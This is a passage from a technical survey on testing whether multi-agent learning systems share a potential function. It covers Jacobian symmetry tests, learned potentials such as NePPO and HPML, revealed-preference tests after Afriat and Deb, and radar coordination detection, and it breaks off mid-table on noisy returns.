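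$$\frac{\partial^2 V_i}{\partial \theta_i\,\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial^2 V_j}{\partial \theta_i\,\partial \theta_j}$$

for every pair of agents. Each side is the cross-effect of two tiny changes, one by each agent, divided by the sizes of the changes. The condition is therefore the four-cycle test applied to infinitely small cycles.

Monderer and Shapley proved this condition in their 1996 paper. It entered machine learning mainly through Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, who wanted to stabilise the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They stack all the agents' gradients, each taken with respect to that agent's own weights, into one long vector. The Jacobian $H$ of this vector is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to all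 the weights, and it splits uniquely into

$$H = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12(H + H^\top), \qquad A = \tfrac12(H - H^\top).$$

$S$ is symmetric and $A$ is antisymmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. Each agent's own block of $H$ contains second derivatives of a single function, so that block is always symmetric. All of $A$ therefore comes from pairs of agents whose mixed derivatives differ, and the game has an exact potential if $A$ is zero everywhere. A follow-up paper, *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), uses the same split.

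One summary of the result is the antisymmetric share of $H$, $\lVert A \rVert^2 / \lVert H \rVert^2$, where the squared norm is the sum of squared entries. The share runs from 0 to 1. The values below are for the small games from earlier sections, with each agent's weights reduced to the probability of its first action.

| Game | Agent 1's mixed derivative | Agent 2's mixed derivative | Antisymmetric share |
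|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| Coordination, a match pays 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coordination, a match pays 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Matching pennies | 4 | −4 | 1 |

$A$ can be zero even when the agents' payoffs are directly opposed. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, agent 1 chooses $x$ and loses $x^2 + y^2$, while agent 2 chooses $y$ and gains the same amount. Neither agent's choice affects the other's incentives, so both mixed derivatives are zero and $-x^2 + y^2$ is an exact potential. The conflict is entirely in the dummy terms, $-y^2$ for agent 1 and $x^2$ for agent 2.

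The condition has to hold throughout a region. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Imani and colleagues, 2026) states the converse for an open region without holes: if $A$ is zero everywhere in it, a potential exists there. As with four-cycles, finding that $A$ is zero at sampled points can't prove that a potential exists.

Testing for symmetry is harder with action probabilities because they must sum to one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mixed derivatives with respect to the raw probabilities are the two payoff tables themselves. Those tables differ, so comparing them directly would reject a game that has a potential. *Bench-MFG* (2026) gives the correct condition for mean-field games, which model very large populations, where symmetry is necessary only along directions in which the changes in probability sum to zero. For a two-agent table, this condition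 reduces to the four-cycle test, which the prisoner's dilemma passes. Networks that turn unrestricted numbers into probabilities avoid the problem.

### Estimating the mismatch in large networks

For two agents with a million weights each, $H$ has 4 trillion entries. Random vectors make it possible to estimate the size of the antisymmetric part without computing the matrix. If the entries of $\nu$ are independent standard normal numbers, then

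$$\lVert H - H^\top \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert H\nu - H^\top \nu \rVert^2.$$

*Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses this identity for image generators, where researchers also want to know whether a network's output is the gradient of a single function. *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models* (2022) divides by the size of the whole Jacobian to get the share in the table above. Each random vector requires one product with $H$ and one with its transpose. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that two such products take about as much computation as two ordinary backpropagation passes.

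The antisymmetric share can be misleadingly small because its denominator includes each agent's own curvature. Suppose agent 1 receives $4xy - 20x^2$ and agent 2 receives $-4xy - 20y^2$. The mixed derivatives are 4 and −4, as in matching pennies, but the penalties on each agent's own choice dominate $H$, so the share is only 1%. Dividing by only the blocks that involve two different agents would give 100%, as before.

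Simulated returns add another complication. The usual policy-gradient loss for agent $i$ contains the sampled actions and returns but not agent $j$'s weights, although those weights influence which episodes occur. Differentiating the loss again with respect to $\theta_j$ therefore gives zero, whatever the true mixed derivative. If the agents have separate networks, the same reasoning that produces the policy gradient gives the mismatch directly:

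$$\frac{\partial^2 (V_i - V_j)}{\partial \theta_i\,\partial \theta_j} = \mathbb{E}\left[h_i\, h_j^\top\,(R_i - R_j)\right].$$

Here $R_i$ is agent $i$'s return in an episode, and $h_i$ is the gradient, with respect to $\theta_i$, of the log-probability of all the actions agent $i$ took in that episode. The test depends on the returns only through their difference, so agents with identical rewards pass automatically. In matching pennies with both probabilities at ½, the product of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is 4 after a match and −4 after a mismatch, and $R_1 - R_2$ is 2 after a match and −2 after a mismatch. Every episode therefore gives 8, which is the difference between the two agents' mixed derivatives, 4 and −4. For large networks, projecting $h_i$ and $h_j$ onto random directions reduces the calculation to one number per episode. Agents that share a network need separate copies for this test, because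 otherwise no agent can deviate alone.

Estimation errors can accumulate when there are many agents. *MultiLRSGA* (2026) considers an antisymmetric part built from a separate estimate for each agent's gradient. If each estimate is within $\delta$ of its true value, the resulting matrix is within $(h-1)\delta$ of its true value for $h$ agents. With ten agents, the error bound for the matrix is nine times the bound for each estimate.

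The test's result can also depend on whether the tester differentiates the payoffs or the training algorithm's updates. Suppose two agents have the same reward $\Phi$, but the second learns twice as fast. Their updates are then $\partial\Phi/\partial\theta_1$ and $2\,\partial\Phi/\partial\theta_2$, whose mixed derivatives differ by a factor of two even though the game has a potential. Zhang and colleagues make the more general point that a shared reward doesn't remove the mismatch unless the combined updates are the exact gradient of one objective. Their method can correct for known differences in learning rate by measuring distances between policies in suitable units.

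That method, HPML, looks for the potential that best explains the updates across all the sampled policies. The graph version links each sampled set of policies to its four nearest neighbours and computes the component of the average update along each link. It then fits a potential by least squares, much as the decomposition behind potentialness does for payoff tables. HPML discards the remainder, which no potential explains, and trains the agents on the fitted part.

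Zhang and colleagues tested HPML on ten scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social situations for multi-agent learning. The graph version averaged 98.7% of the normalised return, a version with a neural network as the potential averaged 98.2%, and MAPPO, the algorithm both build on, averaged 78.1%. On three representative scenarios, the average unexplained remainder was 0.074 for the graph version and 411.326 for the neural one. The first figure probably measures differences along links and the second differences between whole update vectors, so the two are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues report no remainder for unmodified MAPPO. The results support HPML as a training method but don't show how close the Melting Pot games are to having a potential.

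Policies sampled from a single training run also make a poor test. If they lie along one path, adding up the updates along it gives a function that fits almost any game. The samples need to spread out enough to form loops that enclose some area.

### What cycling and convergence show

In an exact potential game, simultaneous gradient steps raise the potential if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough, so training can't return to an earlier point. A lasting cycle under those conditions therefore rules out both an exact and a weighted potential. In matching pennies, the standard example, both agents continuously follow their gradients and their pair of probabilities circles the point where each plays heads with probability ½, staying at a fixed distance from it as long as neither probability reaches 0 or 1.

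Real training rarely meets those conditions. A single learner can cycle if its steps are too large. With a payoff of $-x^2/2$ and steps of twice the gradient, $x$ flips between positive and negative forever. Sampling noise, momentum and value estimates that lag behind the policies can also make behaviour recur. Reducing the learning rate is a useful check. In the single-learner example, halving it takes $x$ to zero in one step. A rotation that comes from the agents' incentives persists after halving, but each cycle takes about twice as many steps.

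Convergence is much weaker evidence, because many games without a potential also have stable equilibria. With the payoffs $4xy - 20x^2$ and $-4xy - 20y^2$ from the example above, small gradient steps bring both $x$ and $y$ to zero even though the agents' cross-effects have opposite signs. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) proves a similar result for a family of control problems. When the interactions between agents are asymmetric, the game has no exact potential, but agents that each follow their own policy gradient still reach an approximate equilibrium.

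Convergence is even weaker evidence of a shared objective when the algorithm is designed to suppress cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues use the antisymmetric part to adjust the agents' updates. In their test on a generative adversarial network, ordinary simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while the adjusted version converged quickly. The adjustment changed how the networks learned but not their payoffs, so it had no effect on whether a potential exists.

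### Learning a potential with NePPO

Kalanther and colleagues train a potential and the agents' policies together. Their algorithm, NePPO (Near-Potential Policy Optimization), does not try to fit every deviation, as the gap α would require. For a candidate potential $\Phi$, it first finds policies $\pi^\Phi$ from which no agent can raise $\Phi$ by deviating alone. It then finds each agent's best response $b_i$ to the others, judged by the agent's own reward, and computes

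$$F_i(\Phi) = \left[\Phi(\pi^\Phi) - \Phi(b_i, \pi^\Phi_{-i})\right] + \left[V_i(b_i, \pi^\Phi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi^\Phi)\right].$$

The first bracket is how much the potential falls when agent $i$ switches to its best response. The second bracket is agent $i$'s regret. Neither can be negative, so no agent's regret exceeds its $F_i$. NePPO searches for the $\Phi$ with the smallest worst-case $F_i$, which makes $\pi^\Phi$ an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

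In practice, $\Phi$ is the discounted sum of a per-step reward with adjustable weights $w$. Each iteration works as follows.

1. Shift $w$ by a small amount in a random direction and by the same amount in the opposite direction.
2. For each of the two candidates, train all the agents as a team on the candidate's reward.
3. For each candidate, train every agent's best response to its own reward while the others stay fixed.
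4. Estimate every $F_i$ from simulated runs, and combine them into a smooth approximation of the largest one.
5. Move $w$ towards the candidate with the lower result.

With $n$ agents, each iteration has two rounds of team training and $2n$ rounds of best-response training, each of which continues from the previous iteration.

The first test is a small matrix game, in which the candidate potential is $w$ times agent 1's payoff plus $1-w$ times agent 2's. The search settled near $w = 0.75$.

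| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoffs | $\Phi$ at $w = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| A1, B2 | 1, 0.5 | 0.875 |
| A2, B1 | 0.5, 1.75 | 0.8125 |
| A2, B2 | 0, 2 | 0.5 |

$\Phi$ is highest at (A1, B1), which is the game's equilibrium. Neither agent can gain by switching alone, so both values of $F_i$ are zero and the fit is perfect. MAPPO, which maximises the plain average of the two payoffs, reached (A2, B1), where agent 1 can gain 0.5 by switching.

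But the game has no exact potential, because its cross-effects, −0.5 and 0.75, are unequal. Their opposite signs also rule out a weighted potential. The learned $\Phi$ is wrong away from the equilibrium. If agent 1 plays A2, agent 2 gains 0.25 by switching from B1 to B2, yet $\Phi$ falls by 0.3125. NePPO's objective does not include that deviation.

Kalanther and colleagues state this limit as a proposition. If $\Phi$ is an exact potential of the game, the fit is perfect, meaning every $F_i(\Phi)$ is zero, but every $F_i(\Phi)$ can also be zero in a game that has no potential. Their example of a game with no potential is the matrix game above.

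A candidate $\Phi$ can fit perfectly without containing any information about the agents' incentives. In matching pennies, for example, if $\Phi$ is zero everywhere, no agent can raise it, so any policies qualify as $\pi^\Phi$. These include the equilibrium in which each agent plays heads or tails with equal probability. Neither agent can gain by leaving that equilibrium, so every $F_i$ is zero. The same construction works in any game with an equilibrium, including every finite game. A positive $F_i$ therefore shows that the candidate tested is not an exact potential, but a perfect fit is evidence only that the policies are in equilibrium.

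The larger test is Simple World Comm, a simulated chase. One team collects food and tries to avoid capture by the other team, which is guided by a leader that can always see its targets. The candidate reward is a weighted average of all the agents' rewards, with weights that depend on the current state. After training, Kalanther and colleagues froze all but one agent, trained that agent to exploit the others, and recorded how much it gained.

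| Algorithm | What it optimises | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| NePPO | the learned potential | 17.26 |
| IPPO | each agent's own reward | 23.90 |
| MAPPO | the sum of rewards | 51.78 |

MAPPO did badly because it learned to maximise one team's reward at the other's expense. NePPO's policies were the hardest to exploit, but the regret figures are lower bounds, since the training used to find a profitable deviation may miss the best one. The figures also don't measure how well the learned potential describes deviations elsewhere in the game.

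### A learned potential for racing

In *α-RACER*, Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry (2024) come closer to testing for a potential, because they fit one across a wide range of situations. They simulated 4,000 three-car races, each 50 seconds long. Each car's driving policy had five adjustable parameters, such as how closely to follow the ideal line and how strongly to block a car behind. A car's reward was its progress relative to its best-placed rival.

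They trained one network per car to predict its long-run payoff from the positions of the cars and everyone's parameters. They then trained another network, the potential, to minimise the largest mismatch between a car's predicted gain and the change in the potential. During a race, a car repeatedly chooses the parameters that maximise this potential for the current positions.

The mismatch stayed within 10% of the range of the payoffs, with a median of about 2%. At the parameters that maximised the potential, the car's regret stayed within 3% of that range. Kalaria and colleagues measured the mismatch on their training samples, so it could be larger on other data. The payoffs were also predictions, and the mismatch doesn't include their errors. The range of payoffs covers all race positions, from far ahead to far behind. Changing the driving parameters may change the payoff by only a small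 part of that range, so a mismatch of 2% could still be large compared with the gain from a typical deviation.

A race can have a near-potential even though only one car can win. If the cars never interfered with one another, each car's reward would be its own progress minus a term it couldn't affect, and the total progress of all the cars would be an exact potential. Blocking, overtaking and near-collisions complicate this because one car's choice changes what another can gain. A low median mismatch could partly reflect moments when the cars were far apart, so measuring the mismatch in close racing would be a more demanding test.

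The car using the learned potential ran 99 races against each type of opponent. It won 91 against cars trained by self-play, 76 against cars using its own method with a tenth of the data, and 73 against cars that repeatedly computed short-range best responses. Kalaria and colleagues don't claim to have optimised the self-play opponents. The wins show that the car drove effectively, which it could have done even if the learned potential was inaccurate.

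### Alignment with an objective chosen in advance

The tests so far check whether any common function exists. A designer often has a particular one in mind, such as the total area that a group of robots surveys, and wants to know whether each agent's reward encourages it. Adrian Agogino and Kagan Tumer measured this with factoredness, the share of an agent's unilateral changes that move its own reward and the global objective $G$ in the same direction.

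If every agent's reward always rises, falls or stays level together with $G$, then $G$ is an ordinal potential. Low factoredness may only mean that the designer chose the wrong $G$. In the prisoner's dilemma, factoredness is 0% when $G$ is the sum of payoffs, because every defection helps the defector and lowers the sum. It is 100% when $G$ is the number of defectors, which is the game's exact potential. High factoredness doesn't prove that a potential exists. Matching pennies has no potential, but a suitable $G$ can rise on three of the four improving moves in the game's cycle, which gives 75%.

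Difference rewards enforce the alignment instead of testing it. Each agent receives

$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $c_i$ is a fixed default action, often equivalent to removing the agent. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so it is a dummy term, and $G$ is an exact potential by construction. Suppose $G$ counts the sites that at least one of two robots visits. If both go to the same site, each receives 0, because the other would have covered it anyway. A robot that moves to an empty site raises its own reward from 0 to 1 and $G$ from 1 to 2.

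Compared with giving every robot $G$ itself, difference rewards remove much of the variation caused by the other robots, so each robot can more easily detect the effect of its own choices. But they require an estimate of what would have happened without that robot. If the designer subtracts the default at each step of a game with changing states, an agent can influence the terms subtracted later, so the long-run guarantee generally fails. It holds if the designer instead subtracts the return $G$ would have produced had the agent followed a default policy from the start.

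### Language-model agents

The same questions arise when several language models learn together. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's deviation gain as the most it could gain by changing only its own policy. This is regret, so it indicates whether the models are in equilibrium but not whether they have a common potential.

Some of the surveyed systems can be classified without simulation. In SPIRAL (2025), two language-model agents learn by playing zero-sum text games against each other. In a zero-sum game, the two agents' cross-effects are equal and opposite, so they satisfy the exact test only if they are all zero. A zero-sum game therefore has no exact potential if one player's best reply depends on what the other does.

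Hao and colleagues also describe mixed motives with the formula

$$u_i = \lambda_i v_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,v,$$

where $v_i$ is the agent's private payoff, $v$ is a payoff for the whole team and $\lambda_i$ is the agent's degree of self-interest. If each private payoff depends only on that agent's own action and every $\lambda_i$ is below 1, the game has a weighted potential, $v + \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_i} v_i$. If private payoffs also depend on what the others do, a shared team payoff is no guarantee.

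Other researchers build the common objective into the set-up. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) analyses several language models that write successive parts of one answer, for example a planner, a solver and a verifier. Each part has its own reward, and the training objective is the average of these rewards. If every model learns from that average, they all have the same reward, so the average is a potential by assumption.

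Rewarding each model only for its own part would change this, even if the quality of each part didn't depend on the others. The planner's reward would depend only on the plan, so its cross-effect would be zero. But the solver reads the plan before it writes, so a different plan can change how much the solver gains by switching policies. The cross-effects would then differ, and the game would have no exact potential. Su and Wu's measure of alignment compares the separate models' rewards with the reward a single model would receive for the whole task. Like factoredness, it concerns an objective chosen in advance.

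An empirical game is the most direct way to measure the incentives of such models. Its rows and columns could be saved versions from different stages of training, or different instructions given to a fixed model. In LLM-Nash, a framework that Hao and colleagues describe, a model's strategies are the prompts that guide its reasoning. Two models with ten prompts each would need 100 pairings, and passing the test would cover only those prompts, not the countless others the models could respond to.

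## Inferring a common potential from observed behaviour

Payoff tables and simulators give the tester access to rewards, but an outsider may see only what the agents choose as conditions change, such as how much electricity several households use as the tariff varies. Economists have studied this problem under the name "revealed preference" since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. If an agent picks one option when it could have afforded another, it presumably likes the chosen option at least as much, and the preferences inferred from enough such choices can contradict one another.

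### Afriat's theorem for one agent

At observation $t$, an agent faces prices $p_t$ for two or more goods and spends its whole budget on a bundle $x_t$. The prices need not be money. They can be any known costs that make some actions more expensive than others. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the choices are consistent with maximising one fixed utility, which rises with every good, if and only if there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that

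$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

for every pair of observations $s$ and $t$. Here $u_t$ is the utility of the bundle chosen at observation $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra unit of budget at that point.

Suppose an agent buys the bundle $(0,1)$ at prices $(1,2)$ and the bundle $(1,0)$ at prices $(2,1)$. Each time it pays 2 when the other bundle would have cost 1. The inequalities become $u_2 \le u_1 - \lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - \lambda_2$, which cannot both hold, so no fixed utility explains the choices.

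In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) emphasises that if any increasing utility fits a finite record of choices, a concave one does too. Assuming concavity (roughly, that extra units are worth less and less) therefore doesn't reduce the set of records that can be explained when there is only one agent, but the assumption matters a great deal when there are several.

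### The multi-agent version

Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, extended the theorem to agents whose choices affect one another. All $n$ agents face the same prices, each has its own budget, and the analyst sees every agent's bundle $x_t^i$. The record is consistent with Nash equilibrium play in a game with an increasing, concave potential if and only if there are numbers $\phi_t$ and $\lambda_t^i > 0$ such that

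$$\phi_s \le \phi_t + \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_t^i\, p_t \cdot (x_s^i - x_t^i)$$

for every pair of observations. Each agent has its own $\lambda$, but they all share one potential level $\phi_t$ per observation.

If a concave potential exists, it lies on or below its tangent plane at each observed equilibrium. Each agent is already choosing its best affordable bundle, so the slope of the potential in that agent's purchases is proportional to the prices, and putting those slopes into the tangent plane gives the inequality. Conversely, any solution produces a potential,

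$$\phi(x) = \min_t \Big\{ \phi_t + \sum_i \lambda_t^i\, p_t \cdot (x^i - x_t^i) \Big\}.$$

At observation $t$ this function equals $\phi_t$. An agent that switches alone to another affordable bundle cannot make the $t$-th expression exceed $\phi_t$, so it cannot raise the minimum either.

The inequalities are linear in the unknowns and still hold if every unknown is multiplied by the same positive number, so a linear program can search for a solution with $\lambda_t^i \ge 1$ in place of $\lambda_t^i > 0$. With ten agents and 100 observations, there are 1,100 unknowns and 9,900 inequalities. This test grows linearly with the number of agents, while the payoff-table tests grow exponentially.

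Deb also shows that total purchases and individual budgets can be enough to refute a concave potential. With only this data, the individual bundles are also unknown, and they multiply the unknown $\lambda$s, so the problem is no longer linear.

### A record that passes and one that fails

Deb gives an example in which two agents buy the following bundles.

| | Prices | Agent 1 buys | Agent 2 buys |
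|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 6) | (1, 0) |
| Observation 2 | (2, 1) | (6, 2) | (0, 1) |

Agent 1 spends 14 each time, although its other bundle would have cost 10. On its own it would fail Afriat's test. Agent 2 spends 1 each time and could not have afforded its other bundle, which cost 2. The two inequalities are

$$\phi_2 \le \phi_1 - 4\lambda_1^1 + \lambda_1^2, \qquad \phi_1 \le \phi_2 - 4\lambda_2^1 + \lambda_2^2.$$

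They hold if $\phi_1 = \phi_2$, agent 1's $\lambda$ is 1 and agent 2's is 4, so the record passes.

Up to a constant, the resulting potential is $z_1 + z_2 + \min(z_1, z_2)$, where $z$ is agent 1's bundle plus four times agent 2's. This potential rewards a balance between the two goods, and $z$ is $(6, 6)$ at both observations. Agent 1's choices look inconsistent in isolation, but they make sense if agent 1 is compensating for agent 2.

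Now suppose both agents buy $(1,3)$ at prices $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$ at prices $(2,1)$, which is one way to fill in the totals in another of Deb's examples. Each spends 7 when its other bundle would have cost 5, so

$$\phi_2 \le \phi_1 - 2(\lambda_1^1 + \lambda_1^2), \qquad \phi_1 \le \phi_2 - 2(\lambda_2^1 + \lambda_2^2).$$

The first inequality puts $\phi_2$ below $\phi_1$ and the second puts $\phi_1$ below $\phi_2$, so the record fails.

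With only two observations, a record fails only if, in each observation, every agent could have afforded the bundle it chose in the other, and at least one agent had budget to spare. If even one agent could not have afforded its other bundle in one observation, the record passes, because a large $\lambda$ on that comparison can outweigh all the others. A pass with many agents and few observations is therefore weak evidence. Relative prices must also change between observations, since otherwise no record can fail.

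### Why "some equilibrium of some game" is hard to refute

Without assuming a common potential, the analyst hypothesises only that each agent responds optimally to the others under some payoff function of its own. *Interdependent Preferences, Potential Games and Household Consumption* (Deb, 2008) proves that this hypothesis restricts an agent's choices only across observations in which the other agents' actions are all unchanged. If any of those actions changes, the analyst can attribute any change in the agent's behaviour to it. When quantities vary continuously, exact repetition is rare, so the hypothesis rules out almost no behaviour.

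A concave potential removes this freedom because a single function has to explain every agent's choices. Each agent's choice reveals the slope of that function with respect to the agent's own purchases. Together, the choices reveal its slope in every direction, and because the function is concave, those slopes set upper limits on its value elsewhere.

At the other extreme, the agents might ignore one another. If each agent passes Afriat's test on its own, the sum of their utilities is a concave potential, so the group also passes Deb's test. The three hypotheses are nested, as these records show (all at prices $(1,2)$ and then $(2,1)$).

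| Agent 1's bundles | Agent 2's bundles | Some Nash equilibrium | Concave potential | Each agent consistent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | fails | fails | fails |
| (1, 3), (3, 1) | (1, 3), (3, 1) | passes | fails | fails |
| (2, 6), (6, 2) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | passes | passes | fails |

Most of the power to refute a common potential comes from assuming that the potential is concave. Deb proves that, with two observations, assuming a potential without requiring concavity rules out no behaviour that Nash equilibrium doesn't already rule out.

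Even agents with identical rewards can therefore fail the test. Suppose two agents supply parts for a joint product. One design needs 1 part of the first kind and 3 of the second from each agent, and the other needs 3 and 1. Both agents receive the same reward, which is the number of products completed (fractions count) plus 0.01 for every part either of them supplies. With a budget of 7 each, both supplying $(1,3)$ is an equilibrium at prices $(1,2)$, and both supplying $(3,1)$ is an equilibrium at prices $(2,1)$, because an agent that changes design alone leaves most of the parts unmatched. These choices are the failing record above. At each observation the agents are stuck with the more expensive design and could do better only by switching together. Their shared reward has two peaks, so it isn't concave.

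### Applications and noisy observations

*Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) brought Afriat's theorem and its multi-agent version to signal processing, using datasets from auctions, electricity use and Twitter. In *PAC Algorithms for Detecting Nash Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Aprem (2016) developed a test for equilibrium play in groups of agents and applied it to Twitter and energy markets. They wanted to detect equilibrium play partly because it helps predict how information will spread.

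Krishnamurthy also describes a security application. Several agents choose their distances from a set of sensors, and the prices are the costs of moving away from each sensor. Malicious agents care about avoiding detection and about one another's positions, while harmless agents move at random. The test can distinguish purposeful from random movement, but passing it wouldn't prove that the agents are cooperating, because agents that avoid the sensors independently would pass too.

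Recorded choices usually contain errors, and even a small error can make an otherwise consistent record fail the test. Krishnamurthy (2025) handles this for a single agent in three steps.

1. Find the smallest slack $\tau$ that makes the inequalities solvable when $p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t) + \tau$ replaces $p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$.
2. Simulate the measurement errors $\epsilon_t$ many times, and each time record $M$, the largest value of $p_t \cdot (\epsilon_t - \epsilon_s)$ over all pairs of different observations.
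3. Reject the hypothesis if $M$ exceeds $\tau$ in less than a chosen share of the simulations, such as 5%.

If the true choices are consistent, a slack of $M$ is always enough, so the test wrongly rejects them at most 5% of the time. The same argument works for Deb's inequalities if we include the slack in every agent's term and $M$ covers all the agents' errors.

In the failing record above, the smallest slack is 2. If each recorded quantity has an independent, normally distributed error, the test rejects at the 5% level only when the standard deviation of that error is below about 0.28. The quantities are 1 and 3, so fairly modest errors can hide the violation.

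The guarantee covers only false rejections, and it requires the analyst to know how the errors are distributed. If the true choices are consistent, then $\tau \le M$. Krishnamurthy's theorem also states the converse, but this does not hold in general, because large errors can turn an inconsistent record into one that needs no slack. To make such misses less likely, Krishnamurthy proposes choosing the prices with an algorithm that perturbs them at random, estimates how often the test misses a violation, and moves towards prices that expose violations more often.

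### Detecting coordination in radar networks

A related set of tests checks whether several agents jointly optimise. *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) takes the position of a target that several adaptive radars are tracking. It treats the target's manoeuvres as prices and the radars' signals as purchases. The radars coordinate if they divide their total power to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, so that no radar can do better without another doing worse.

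The target observes the network's total output but only part of each radar's signal. The test therefore has to search over the ways the total could be divided among the radars. This requires a mixed-integer program, which is harder to solve than a linear one. In simulations with three radars and ten observations, coordinated signals passed the test. The test rejected 95 of 100 datasets in which every signal was random.

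The hypothesis of coordinated radars differs from that of a common potential in two ways. The radars solve one problem together under a shared budget, whereas agents in a potential game choose separately and can end up at an outcome that is bad for all of them, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each radar's utility also depends only on its own signal, whereas a potential allows agents to affect one another's payoffs.

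In practice, the coordination test has trouble distinguishing a coordinated network from radars that each maximise their own utility under separate budgets. When every signal is visible, the test applies Afriat's inequalities to each radar separately, with nothing to link the radars, so independent optimisers would pass too. The 95 rejections show only that the test can detect random behaviour. Summing the inequalities over the radars gives Deb's inequalities, so any record that passes this test also passes the potential test.

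The inequalities allow the weights on the radars' utilities to change at every observation. A stricter test would keep the weights fixed. All the radars would then need the same $\lambda_t$ at each observation, once the weights are absorbed into the utilities. This would link the radars and exclude some independent optimisers, and the test would still be a linear program when every signal is visible.

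*Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2023) added the slack-based detector for noisy signals, again with a limit on false rejections. In its simulations, coordinated networks scored consistently higher than random ones. But as the noise approached zero, the score fell to zero even for coordinated networks, so the detector would reject them. This contradicts the limit on false rejections, so numerical error in the simulation is a likely cause.

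Once a network passes the test, the solution to the inequalities also gives an estimate of each radar's utility. In *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024) choose the estimate that performs best under the worst plausible noise. In simulations with three agents, this roughly halved the worst-case error, from 0.90 to 0.46, but slightly raised the average error, from 0.063 to 0.069.

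### Learning agents and hidden rewards

All these tests assume that the agents have finished adapting to each set of conditions. Suppose two agents both receive the sum of the logarithms of all the quantities they buy. This shared reward is concave, and each agent's best response is always to spend half its budget on each of the two goods. But suppose the agents adapt one period late, and buy in the proportions that were best at the previous prices. If prices alternate between $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ and each agent has a budget of 5, both buy $(1,2)$ at the first prices and $(2,1)$ at the second. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 4, so their purchases fail the tests even though their incentives are perfectly aligned.

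It helps to hold each set of conditions fixed until behaviour settles and to discard the earlier observations. If a few bad observations remain, an analyst can look for the largest share of the record that is consistent with a common potential. The single-agent version of this measure is the Houtman–Maks index, which Krishnamurthy notes is computationally intractable in general. The result needs careful interpretation, because discarding enough observations will make any record pass.

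Passing the test doesn't identify the rewards that the agents were trained on. Deb's proof sets every agent's utility equal to the potential, so any record that passes is consistent with a team whose members have identical rewards. It is equally consistent with rivals. Deb gives the example of two bankers who each care about how their own car and suits compare with the other's. Each is worse off when the other buys a better car, yet their game has a concave potential. The two cases differ in the dummy terms, which never affect an agent's own choices and so can't be inferred from the record. The potential isn't unique either, since different solutions to the inequalities give different functions.

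Agents that know about the test can make inference even harder. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar can give up a little performance so that its true utility only barely satisfies Afriat's inequalities. An analyst who picks a utility from the middle of the possible range would then misjudge the radar's objective.

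## Noisy returns

When payoffs are averaged over simulated episodes, the exact test almost always rejects the resulting table, even if the game has a potential. Exact potential games form a lower-dimensional subspace of all payoff tables, so if returns vary continuously, the estimate has zero probability of lying exactly in it. Running more episodes brings the estimate closer to this subspace, but the probability remains zero.

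If all the agents receive the same reward and the tester takes their returns from the same episodes, their errors are identical and every four-cycle still sums to zero despite the noise. A cycle can also sum to zero by chance if returns have only a few possible values, such as a win or a loss. Otherwise, the tester has to judge whether a non-zero sum is larger than sampling error would produce.

### The error in one four-cycle

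Suppose the tester runs $K$ episodes for each combination of policies, and each agent's return has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across episodes. Each average then has variance $\sigma^2/K$. A four-cycle sum $S$ adds four averages and subtracts four others. If their errors are independent, the variances add, so the estimate $\hat S$ has variance $8\sigma^2/K$. With $\sigma = 10$, a standard error of 0.5 requires 3,200 episodes per combination.

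One episode usually gives both agents' returns, so their errors may be related. At each of the four combinations, the sum contains only the difference between the two agents' payoffs, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat S) = \frac{4\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i - R_j)}{K}.$$

Noise that affects both agents equally cancels out, while noise that helps one at the other's expense counts double.

| Correlation between the agents' returns | Variance of the sum | Episodes per combination for a standard error of 0.5 |
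|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.8\sigma^2/K$ | 320 |
| 0 | $8\sigma^2/K$ | 3,200 |
| −1 (zero-sum game) | $16\sigma^2/K$ | 6,400 |

With a standard error of 0.5, a 5% test flags any sum above 0.98 in absolute value. It detects a true sum of 1.4 about four times in five. Detecting a true sum of 0.7 equally often takes four times as many episodes.

### Testing many cycles at once

Four agents with seven actions each give 129,654 four-cycles. Even if the game has a potential, a 5% test on each cycle flags about 6,500 of them by chance. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem for estimated payoffs by limiting the chance of even one error. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

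| Cycles tested | Number | False flags expected without correction | Standard errors needed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
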